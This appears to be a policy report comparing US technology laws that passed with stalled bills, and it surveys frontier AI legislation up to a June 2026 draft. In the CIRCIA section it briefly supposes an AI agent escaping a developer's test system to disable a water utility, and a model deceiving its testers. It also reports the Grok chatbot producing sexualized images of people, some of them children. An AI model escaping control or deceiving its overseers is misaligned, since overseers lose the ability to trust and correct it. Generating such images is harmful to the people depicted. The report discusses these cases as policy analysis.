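| Industry position | Divided; major trade groups against | Trade groups critical, but prefer it to the Senate bill | Major trade groups against | A major trade group against |
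| Leadership | Senate leaders for; House Speaker had reservations | House committee leaders for; key senators against | Senate committee leaders for; House leaders backed another text | Senate Commerce chair for |
| Vehicle or deadline | None | None of its own | Possible trade for AI preemption | None of their own |
| Triggering event | Facebook leak | Verdicts against social media companies | Verdicts against social media companies | Reports of harm to children who used chatbots |

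## What carried the technology bills that passed?

KOSA's sponsors introduced it in February 2022, and it is still not law. Congress passed the 1998 children's privacy law, which COPPA 2.0 would update, in about three months by putting it in a spending bill. Later laws on reporting cyberattacks, TikTok and the sale of data abroad also passed inside larger bills, while a 2025 law on intimate images passed on its own. Some of these laws have changed little so far. After the president signs a law, an agency may still have to write rules for it, and someone has to enforce it.

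### A children's privacy law in three months

In March 1998 the FTC surveyed 212 websites aimed at children and found that 89% collected personal information and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it. That July, Senators Richard Bryan, a Nevada Democrat, and John McCain, the Arizona Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The law requires websites aimed at children, and other sites that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. The FTC and state attorneys general can enforce it, but parents cannot sue under it.

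The first version would also have made sites notify the parents of older children, up to age 16. The main objection, raised by civil liberties groups, was that a 15-year-old might then be afraid to look up information on abuse or birth control. The sponsors limited the bill to children under 13 and revised it with help from online companies. Congressional leaders then added it to that October's spending bill.

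COPPA took effect fairly quickly. Congress gave the FTC a year to write the detailed rule, the agency met the deadline, and companies had to comply from April 2000. The penalties eventually became large. Google agreed to pay $170 million over YouTube in 2019, and Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $275 million in 2022. It is less clear how well the law protects children, because many sites responded by banning users under 13, and many children got around the ban by entering false birth dates.

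The spending bill that contained COPPA also contained the Child Online Protection Act, which made it a crime for commercial websites to show minors sexual material that the law defined as harmful to them. COPPA took effect, but courts blocked the Child Online Protection Act on free speech grounds before it could, and the government lost its last appeal in 2009.

### Reporting cyberattacks

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 covers organizations that run essential services, such as hospitals, power plants and water utilities. They will have to report a serious cyberattack to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

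Two cyberattacks persuaded members of Congress that voluntary reporting was not enough. In December 2020, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had entered federal agencies through SolarWinds software. The following May, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the East Coast's fuel. CISA's acting director told senators that the agency heard about the pipeline attack only when the FBI brought it in, according to CBS News' *White House backs bill requiring mandatory cyber reporting to CISA* (2022).

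Companies had resisted mandatory reporting for years, partly because a report could give regulators and plaintiffs evidence against them. CIRCIA reduces that risk. Regulators may not base an enforcement action on a company's report, and plaintiffs may not obtain the report for use in a trial (Jaikaran 2024, *CIRCIA*, Congressional Research Service). A company that doesn't report loses much of this protection, because CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to regulators or prosecutors.

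Neither CISA nor the companies got everything they wanted. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, had asked for the power to fine companies that failed to report, but Congress gave the agency only subpoena power. Industry groups wanted a less definite deadline than 72 hours and did not get it, according to CyberScoop's *Major cyber incident reporting requirement, CISA budget hike*. Still, the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, praised the final bill for giving companies clear instructions before an attack.

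### A failure in the defense bill

In September 2021 the House added a cyber incident reporting requirement to its version of the annual defense bill. Republican Senator Rick Scott of Florida thought the bipartisan Senate proposal covered too many businesses and wanted to limit ransom reports to operators of critical infrastructure. Negotiators left the reporting requirement out of the final bill, published that December. A Senate aide blamed Republican leader Mitch McConnell, while Scott's spokesman denied that Scott had tried to remove it and said negotiators had agreed to his change the night before (The Record's *Democrats accuse GOP of scuttling incident reporting in massive defense bill*). The House sponsors said "the clock ran out" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Chairs Thompson, Clarke Statement on Cyber Incident Report Language Excluded from NDAA*, 2021).

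Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and officials feared it would retaliate against American sanctions with cyberattacks. At a classified briefing four days later, the homeland security secretary urged senators to act. The next day the Senate unanimously passed a package of cybersecurity bills that included the reporting requirement.

The Justice Department then objected publicly, with Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco saying the bill left the FBI "on the sidelines" because companies would report only to CISA. The committee had already amended the bill to require CISA to share reports with other agencies within 24 hours. Investigators' objections had helped stop the Email Privacy Act in 2016, but this time the White House backed the bill despite the department's objections. Congressional leaders put the reporting requirement into a $1.5 trillion spending bill, which President Joe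 Biden signed on March 15.

The invasion of Ukraine made the Senate move faster on CIRCIA and made it harder for anyone to object. But if Scott's spokesman was right, negotiators had resolved the main dispute in December and simply missed the defense bill's deadline. In that case, CIRCIA had a good chance of getting into the next large package even without the war.

### A rule more than four years in the making

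CIRCIA left CISA to decide exactly which organizations must report and which attacks count, and nobody has to report under the act until the agency's rule takes effect. Congress gave CISA until March 15, 2024 to propose a rule. CISA released its proposal 12 days late and then had 18 months to issue the final rule, a deadline it missed in October 2025.

The government has kept pushing back the final rule. In August 2025 it planned to finish by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). By July 2026 the target was September, after a funding lapse at CISA's parent department had delayed meetings with industry, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1. Such reviews have often taken only a few weeks, according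 to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, but the rule was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). At that point, more than four and a half years after Biden signed the law, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

The law's breadth seems to explain part of the delay. The FTC wrote COPPA's rule in a year, but it was regulating one kind of data from one group of users. CISA had to write a rule for 16 sectors that already faced more than 50 federal reporting requirements. It estimated that its proposal would cover over 300,000 organizations and cost about $2.6 billion over 11 years. Many commenters asked CISA to cover fewer organizations, reduce the paperwork and match other agencies' rules. Congress had set no penalty for missing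 the deadline, so CISA could keep working on these requests while the law had no effect on companies.

CIRCIA is the closest American precedent for a law requiring AI developers to report dangerous incidents, but it puts the duty to report on the victim of an attack. If an AI agent escaped from a developer's test system and disabled a water utility's pumps, the utility would have to report the attack. The developer generally would not, unless it was also a covered company and had suffered a serious incident on its own systems.

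A reporting law for frontier AI could cover a few developers instead of 300,000 organizations, so an agency might write the rule faster. But defining an incident could be harder. A company knows it has been attacked when criminals lock its computers, but developers and officials could reasonably disagree about whether a model caused an incident if it deceived its testers without harming anyone. If Congress left that definition to an agency, the law could wait years for a rule, as CIRCIA has. Congress could instead write the definition into the law, but it would have to agree on one before passing the bill.

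### TikTok and the sale of data abroad

The TikTok law is much more specific. Members of both parties worried that the Chinese government could force the app's owner, ByteDance, to hand over data on 170 million American users or change what those users saw. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 for a bill that would bar app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok had shown users a message urging them to call Congress, and civil liberties groups objected that the government was closing a place where Americans spoke. Donald Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020, now opposed a ban.

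The TikTok bill slowed in the Senate, where Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell had doubts about how it would hold up in court and wanted to give ByteDance more time. House leaders lengthened the deadline for a sale from about six months to nine, with a possible three-month extension, and Cantwell agreed to support the bill. House leaders then attached it to $95 billion in foreign aid, mostly for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, so senators who wanted the aid had to accept the TikTok provisions. The Senate passed the package 79 to 18, and Biden signed it on April 24, 2024.

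The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline. TikTok briefly shut down in the United States. On January 20 Trump, now president again, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he extended the order repeatedly. The law allowed one 90-day extension, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. Trump did not use that procedure. Apple and Google restored the app to their stores in February, after the Justice Department assured them that they would not face penalties, which could have reached $5,000 per user.

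Nobody could easily make the president enforce the law, because private citizens generally cannot sue to force a prosecution. ByteDance still had a reason to sell, since a later administration could have sought penalties. In January 2026, a year after the deadline, it transferred TikTok's American business to a new company with mostly non-Chinese owners and kept just under 20%. It also licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company, and some members of Congress questioned whether the law permitted this. The law led to a sale, but the president largely decided when it happened and what counted as compliance.

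A second technology bill passed in the same foreign aid package. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data, such as health records or precise locations, to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or companies they control. Its sponsors were Frank Pallone and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, whose general privacy bill had failed in 2022. The House had passed this narrower bill 414 to 0, and it faced little organized opposition.

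The ban took effect in June 2024. It covers only companies that resell data they did not collect directly from the people concerned, which leaves a large gap. A broker could not sell a Chinese company a list of soldiers' locations that it had bought from a weather app, but the weather app would not count as a broker if it sold the same list. A separate Justice Department rule has restricted some of those sales since 2025.

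Enforcement of the data-sales law began slowly. In January 2025 EPIC asked the FTC to investigate whether Google was breaking the law by sending data about Americans to Chinese companies during ad auctions. In February 2026 the FTC sent letters to 13 data brokers reminding them of the law. The agency said it had found some of the brokers offering information about who served in the armed forces.

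### Intimate images and the 48-hour rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed as a standalone bill. In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photos of her into fake nude images and shared them on Snapchat. Her family spent months trying to get them removed, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office called the company. Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in 2024.

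The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. It also requires websites and apps that host users' posts to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. The request must include contact details and a statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual, as the National Law Review explains. The act covers nonprofit sites but not email or broadband providers, according to Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*.

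The Senate passed the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent in December 2024, but congressional leaders cut it, along with other measures, from that month's stopgap spending bill. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January, and the Senate passed it again in February. First Lady Melania Trump held an event for it at the Capitol in March. The House passed it under suspension of the rules on April 28 by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it three weeks later. Like CIRCIA, it became law within six months of being dropped from a must-pass bill.

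Large platforms had little reason to oppose the act. Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok all supported it. They already removed such images under their own policies, and the act gave victims no right to sue them.

Free speech groups opposed the 48-hour rule more than the criminal ban. A platform can face a civil penalty for leaving up an image it should have removed, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act protects it if it removes lawful material in good faith. Suppose a politician falsely reported a satirical drawing as a nonconsensual intimate image. A forum run by one volunteer would have two days to judge the complaint and a strong incentive to delete the drawing. Copyright law lets the person who posted material formally contest its removal, and someone who knowingly lies in a complaint may have to pay damages, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither safeguard.

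Trump added to these worries in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because nobody got treated worse online. Later that month, he fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps victims and had long campaigned for a criminal ban, opposed the removal rule partly because it expected selective enforcement. Supporters replied that an image can spread through a school in an afternoon, so a slower process would be useless to the victim. That is a good reason for a short deadline, but not for omitting a way to correct mistakes afterward.

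The criminal ban applied immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare for the removal rule. The FTC began enforcing the rule and opened a complaints website on May 19, 2026, having written to 15 large platforms the week before (FTC, 2026). The next day it warned 12 sites offering "nudify" tools, which remove the clothes from photos of people, that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). The agency objected to the sites' lack of a way for victims to request removal, not to their making the images.

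The most serious known case began before the removal rule applied. In late December 2025, users of X found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photos. Millions of sexualized images appeared, some of them of children, and the company took weeks to get the problem under control, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. The 48-hour rule might have helped victims get images taken down, but each would first have had to find the image and report it.

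In November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users and misled consumers about Grok's safety. SpaceX responded that it is committed to protecting children. The suits concern the AI model's design and marketing, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act barely regulates.

### Answers to the seven questions

None of these five laws lets individuals sue to enforce it.

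| Question | COPPA (1998) | CIRCIA (2022) | TikTok law (2024) | Data-sales law (2024) | TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Data from children under 13 | Reports of serious cyberattacks and ransom payments | TikTok, with a process for similar foreign-owned apps | Data brokers' sales to four countries | Nonconsensual intimate images |
| Do both parties want the same change? | Yes | Yes, after a dispute over who must report | Largely | Yes | Yes |
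| Are state law and enforcement settled? | Yes: FTC and states enforce; no inconsistent state rules | Yes: subpoenas instead of fines | Yes: Justice Department enforces | Yes: FTC enforces | Largely, though critics feared selective enforcement |
| Industry position | Helped revise the bill | Long resisted mandates; large banks backed the final bill | TikTok against | Little organized opposition | Major platforms in favor |
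| Leadership | Senate Commerce chair for | White House and Senate committee leaders for; Justice Department wanted changes | House leaders and president for; Senate Commerce chair won over | House committee leaders for | Senate Commerce chair, president and First Lady for |
| Vehicle or deadline | Spending bill | Spending bill, after failing in the defense bill | Foreign aid package | Foreign aid package | None, after leaders dropped it from a spending bill |
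| Triggering event | FTC survey of children's websites | SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks; invasion of Ukraine | No single event | No single event | AI-made nude images of schoolgirls |

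## What separates the bills that passed from those that stalled?

The five laws in the previous section each covered one subject, but some of the stalled bills did too, so the bills need comparing side by side.

The table below covers nine laws, 12 bills that stalled and several proposals that could still pass in December 2026. "Yes" means a condition held fully or largely. "Partly" means it held only in one chamber, among some members or for some companies. The answers describe the situation when Congress passed each law, or the furthest point each of the other bills reached. Three of the stalled bills (the SECURE Data Act, the Stop the Censorship Act and the Sunset Section 230 Act) will remain formally pending until January 3, but no committee has approved any of them.

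| Bill | One narrow subject? | Do both parties want the same change? | State law and enforcement settled? | Do companies accept it? | Leaders behind it? | Vehicle or deadline? | Triggering event? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA (1994) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Passed |
| Section 230 (1996) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passed |
| COPPA (1998) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Passed |
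| CLOUD Act (2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passed |
| FOSTA (2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Passed |
| CIRCIA (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passed |
| TikTok law (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Passed |
| Data-sales law (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Passed |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Passed |
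| SAFE Act (1997–99) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Stalled |
| Burr-Feinstein draft (2016) | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Stalled |
| Email Privacy Act (2016–18) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Stalled |
| EARN IT Act (2020–23) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | Stalled |
| Health Misinformation Act (2021) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Stalled |
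| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Stalled |
| KOSA (2022–24) | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Stalled |
| Hawley-Blumenthal AI bill (2023) | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | Stalled |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Stalled |
| Stop the Censorship Act (2025) | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Stalled |
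| Sunset Section 230 Act (2025–26) | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | Stalled |
| SECURE Data Act (2026) | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Stalled |
| STOP CSAM Act (2025–26) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Pending |
| KIDS Act (2026) | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Pending |
| Senate KOSA (2026) | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Pending |
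| Senate chatbot bills (2026) | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Pending |

Leaving out the pending proposals and counting only the clear "yes" answers gives these totals:

| Condition | Laws (of 9) | Stalled bills (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties want the same change | 9 | 0 |
| Leaders behind it | 9 | 0 |
| State law and enforcement settled | 9 | 3 |
| One narrow subject | 8 | 4 |
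| Companies accept it | 7 | 3 |
| Vehicle or deadline | 6 | 0 |
| Triggering event | 5 | 3 |

### Which conditions matter most

Every bill that passed had both agreement between the parties and support from leaders, and no stalled bill had both. This finding is partly circular, because a bill cannot pass unless the leaders of both chambers let it through. Saying that leaders backed a bill therefore comes close to saying that it passed.

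Whether the questions of state law and enforcement are settled is a more useful sign, because an observer can usually tell before a vote. They were settled for all nine laws, and none of the nine bills that left them unsettled passed. None of the laws had to replace an established body of state rules. COPPA bars inconsistent state rules, but states had hardly begun to regulate children's websites in 1998. Of the nine, only FOSTA gave victims a clearer path to sue companies, and its sponsors narrowed that path before the bill passed.

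Broad bills also rarely passed. Eight of the 12 narrow bills passed, compared with one of the nine broad ones. That one was Section 230, which freed companies from liability instead of giving them new duties, so they had no reason to object to its breadth.

Acceptance by companies and inclusion in a larger bill both help, but Congress has passed laws without them. Of the seven factors, a triggering event makes the least difference. Eight of the 21 bills had one, and five of those eight became law. If the events had been spread at random among the bills, a result of five or more would have occurred about one time in six.

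Having sponsors from both parties makes no visible difference, since nine of the 12 stalled bills had them. Lopsided votes are not a much better guide, since the Email Privacy Act and KOSA both stalled after winning them.

The SAFE Act and the Email Privacy Act fit the pattern worst. Both were narrow, had company support and raised no serious dispute over state law. But they would have limited the government's powers, and investigators had allies in Congress who could block the bills. The seven questions cover industry's position but don't separately cover that of federal agencies, which mattered more in these two cases.

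### Company lobbying

Of the seven bills that companies mostly opposed, only the TikTok law passed. This is not strong evidence that lobbying stops technology bills, because several of the other six had little chance anyway. The Stop the Censorship Act, for example, had no Democratic support and never got a committee vote.

Research on lobbying finds that money has less influence than this count suggests. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues before the federal government. To avoid picking famous fights, they asked lobbyists which issue they had most recently worked on in Congress (APSA LSS Newsletter, 2010). After four years, policy had not changed on 58 issues, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

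One reason bills stall is that wealthy groups tend to attract wealthy opponents. In January 2012, film studios and record companies wanted Congress to pass two bills against online piracy. Google put a protest link on its home page, Wikipedia shut down its English site for a day, and congressional leaders shelved both bills that week. Technology companies defeated another rich industry, but they also had millions of users on their side. In 2024, TikTok also asked its users to call Congress, but Congress still passed the bill the company opposed.

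Another reason is that existing policy already reflects past lobbying. This matters especially for technology companies, which mostly need to prevent change because they already have Section 230, the freedom to sell strong encryption and no general federal privacy law. In the 98-issue study, groups defending existing policy did better over the first two years when they had more resources than the other side. Companies could therefore have considerable power to block bills even though the overall link between money and success is weak.

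Companies' influence is easier to see in the content of the laws that passed. CALEA placed no limits on encryption, COPPA's sponsors revised their bill with help from online companies, and FOSTA's sponsors narrowed their bill before the main internet trade group endorsed it. Lobbying probably changed what these laws said more than whether they passed.

The president's position seems to matter more than money. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that a typical proposal for change had a 24% chance of success within two years if the administration was not defending existing policy, and a 6% chance if it was. A majority of the House cosponsored the SAFE Act, but the White House opposed it and the bill stalled.

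### Party polarization

Growing polarization between the parties explains the deadlock over Section 230 fairly well, but it explains the other failures less well, because the decisive objection often came from the sponsor's own party. Democratic leaders stopped Democrat Frank Pallone's privacy bill in 2022. Republican leaders stopped three bills with Republican sponsors: Cathy McMorris Rodgers' 2024 privacy bill, Marsha Blackburn's KOSA and, in the 1990s, Bob Goodlatte's SAFE Act.

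Curry and Lee (2022), in *One Obstacle among Many*, traced what happened to 284 policy priorities that majority parties in Congress set between 1985 and 2020. Parties failed completely on 43% of their priorities when they controlled both chambers and the presidency, and on 51% when control was divided. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

When one party controlled Congress and the presidency, the filibuster accounted for a third of the failures. Disagreement within the majority party accounted for the other two-thirds. Some of these bills passed one chamber and stalled in the other, and some never got any formal action. Under divided government, obstacles that the other party controlled, including the filibuster, accounted for 57% of failures.

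These figures may slightly understate the filibuster's effect. Curry and Lee counted a bill as blocked by the filibuster if news reports said that leaders had given up for lack of 60 votes, but leaders do not always explain why they dropped a bill. They also point out that parties complain loudly when the minority blocks them but keep quiet about their own disagreements, which biases the figures in the other direction.

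A party's priorities also differ from most technology bills, which rarely appear in a leader's opening speech, but one related finding applies to both. According to the University of Maryland, an earlier version of the study, covering 254 priorities, found that majority parties achieved only ten clear successes without support from the minority party and its top leaders. A technology bill will therefore normally need support from both parties, and even with that support, its sponsor still has to win over their own party's leaders.

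### Complexity, committees and state law

Technical complexity does not seem to explain which bills stalled. Two of the simplest bills in the table failed to pass. The Email Privacy Act would mainly have extended a warrant rule to older messages, and the Sunset Section 230 Act would have set an end date for an existing law. CIRCIA was much more complicated, but Congress passed it by leaving the hardest definitions to an agency.

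The study of 98 lobbying issues supports this view of complexity. Nearly all the issues were complicated, but 75 had only one or two sides because groups had to unite for or against a particular proposal. Encryption is a partial exception, because the political dispute is about the technical problem itself.

Disputes between committees hurt the SAFE Act, but the committees disagreed because their members wanted different policies, and a single committee would probably have had the same argument. In the lobbying study, only 6.5% of the sides seeking change mentioned disputes over which body should handle an issue as an obstacle, while 28% mentioned cost.

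Displacing state law is the best single explanation for why general privacy bills failed, but it accounts for only three of the 12 stalled bills in the table. The Section 230 bills raised nearly the opposite problem, because they would have exposed companies to more claims under state law. The dispute over KOSA was mainly about who would enforce the duty of care and how. These bills share an unresolved argument about who can take a company to court, under which law and for what.

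### What a crisis can do

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* is political scientists' most influential account of why Congress suddenly acts on a problem it has ignored. Kingdon interviewed more than 240 people involved in federal policymaking, mainly on health and transportation, according to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. His theory has three "streams": problems that people notice, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, and advocates have a short time to use it.

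By the time the House voted on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, fake nude images of schoolgirls had made the problem visible, the Senate had already passed Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar's text, and the First Lady's support had given the House a political reason to move quickly. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) also had a visible problem and favorable politics in 2024, but the two chambers had not agreed on a policy.

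Kingdon's theory is mainly about what gets serious attention, which comes before passage. It is also hard to test, because once a law has passed, it is easy to find a window in hindsight. Thomas Birkland tried to make part of the theory more precise. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Birkland's "potential focusing event" is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The event is called "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much effect it will have.

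*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the type of disaster made a large difference to policy. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended 14 years of deadlock over oil spill cleanup legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because the damage was hard to see and people were already deeply divided over nuclear power. Similarly, DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings attract great attention but seldom change policy, because each side uses the moment to promote its own explanation and remedy.

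The technology bills follow the same pattern. The San Bernardino attack drew more attention to the encryption dispute but did not change what either side wanted. The cyberattacks that preceded CIRCIA pointed more clearly to one remedy, mandatory reporting.

Some of the most useful evidence in the table did not come from a sudden event. COPPA followed an FTC survey. Kingdon would have called the survey an indicator, a measurement that shows how serious a problem is. COPPA gets only a "partly" in the events column, but the survey helped its sponsors more than the pandemic helped sponsors of the Health Misinformation Act.

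### How a bill gets into a larger one

Six of the nine laws passed inside larger bills, and this route has become more common. Volden and Wiseman counted 36 Senate bills in 2017–18 that got past committee and then became law through other measures, and 102 in 2021–22.

In *Just How Unorthodox?*, Reynolds and Hanson (2023) found that a sponsor needs more than a friendly leader and a spending bill. They identified 235 provisions unrelated to spending in the large spending packages that became law from 2007 to 2016, and interviewed ten people, mostly congressional staff, about how such provisions get in.

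Leaders make the final choice, but they rarely add a provision unless the committee responsible for its subject approves. Negotiators also generally need the agreement of the "four corners," the top Republican and top Democrat on the relevant committee in each chamber. Leaders prefer provisions that will gain votes for the package, or at least not lose any. Members had already introduced 94% of the provisions as bills, though many of those bills had never had a hearing or markup. A Senate leadership aide said that a sponsor who shows up the day before is "too late."

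The need for approval by the four corners explains why having a vehicle is so closely correlated with agreement and leadership in the table. The CLOUD Act skipped committee markup, but prosecutors and companies both supported it. The Email Privacy Act, which senators still disputed, was dropped from the 2018 defense bill. Attaching a proposal to a must-pass bill spares it the wait for floor time, but seldom gets it passed if a key committee leader opposes it.

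There are exceptions. A committee aide described negotiations in which each of the four corners could demand something the others disliked in exchange for agreeing to a deal. On average, the added provisions also had slightly less bipartisan sponsorship than laws as a whole. A contested technology bill could pass this way if a powerful member made it their main demand.

Reynolds and Hanson could not compare the provisions that succeeded with the ones that leaders refused, because nobody keeps a list of refusals. Readers can learn more from their interviews about how provisions get in than from their data about why others are left out.

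### How far to trust the comparison

The table contains 21 decided bills, chosen because they are well known or make useful comparisons. Nine of them (43%) passed, a far higher share than for bills in general, so the table cannot be used to estimate the odds that a new bill will pass. Well-known bills are also more likely to be controversial, so the table may exaggerate how much disputes over enforcement matter for technology bills as a whole.

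Many of the answers are judgments, and knowing whether a bill passed can influence them. CIRCIA counts as narrow because it imposes one kind of duty, but that duty could cover 300,000 organizations. FOSTA counts as narrow even though it also covers consensual prostitution. Calling both broad would reduce the number of narrow laws from eight to six. A critic of the EARN IT Act might call that bill broad too, because it could have affected encryption for everyone.

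Timing also makes the bills that passed look better in the table, since their sponsors had until the final vote to resolve objections. In August 2017 the main internet trade group opposed FOSTA, and in March 2024 the Senate Commerce chair had doubts about the TikTok bill. Both bills would have scored worse at those times. CIRCIA would have counted as stalled in December 2021, three months before it passed. A "no" in the table can therefore describe a problem that sponsors still have time to fix.

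The pending bills offer a fairer test because nobody knows yet whether they will pass. If the STOP CSAM Act becomes law as part of the defense bill, it will be the first bill in the table to pass without a settlement on enforcement.

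## Which frontier AI bills has Congress considered?

None of the bills in the comparison sets safety rules for the companies that build frontier AI models. Senators began discussing such rules publicly in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Members of Congress have since proposed licenses, audits, government testing and emergency shutdowns, and some have tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. Neither chamber has passed a bill that regulates frontier developers.

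### The licensing proposals

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested creating a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a license if a company broke safety rules. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's top Democrat and top Republican, preferred licensing. In September 2023 they published a one-page outline under which developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. People harmed by AI could sue the companies, and Section 230 would not protect AI output. Critics feared that licensing would protect the large companies asking for it, because small companies and open-source developers would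 struggle to get licenses. The senators turned parts of the outline into bills, including the Section 230 bill that Ted Cruz blocked, but never introduced a bill to create the full licensing system.

Republican Mitt Romney of Utah and four other senators took up a similar idea in December 2024. Their bill, S. 5616, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud companies that rent out computing power. Romney was about to retire, and the bill lapsed within weeks.

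### Preemption without federal rules

In 2025 Republicans tried to preempt state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. The budget bill the House passed in May included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws regulating AI. Republicans were using reconciliation to avoid a filibuster, so the moratorium had to fit the Senate's budget rules. Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money, which states could refuse if they wanted to keep regulating AI.

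Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about its effect on her state's law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she withdrew her support a day later. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin overstates opposition to preemption, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost.

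That November, President Trump urged Congress to put a single national AI standard into the annual defense bill. Republican leaders dropped the idea in early December. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in." Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, in which he also directed White House advisers to write a legislative recommendation.

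In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, while leaving them general powers such as protecting children. It also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. A state such as California would therefore have lost its frontier safety law without getting a comparable federal one.

### The June 2026 draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to combine preemption with federal safety rules. On June 4, 2026, they and four colleagues released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

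The draft would have made developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and control catastrophic risks. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Developers could have owed up to $1 million a day for violations.

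A bipartisan draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI, for example by punishing an employer whose hiring software discriminated. But California could not have enforced its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. The draft's text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

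The draft also contained many provisions that had little to do with frontier safety. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists provisions on education, fraud, whistleblowers and energy use in data centers, many of them from existing bipartisan bills. One provision would have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035. That law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and Congress had been unable to agree on a long-term renewal. The extension might have helped the draft by giving it a deadline.

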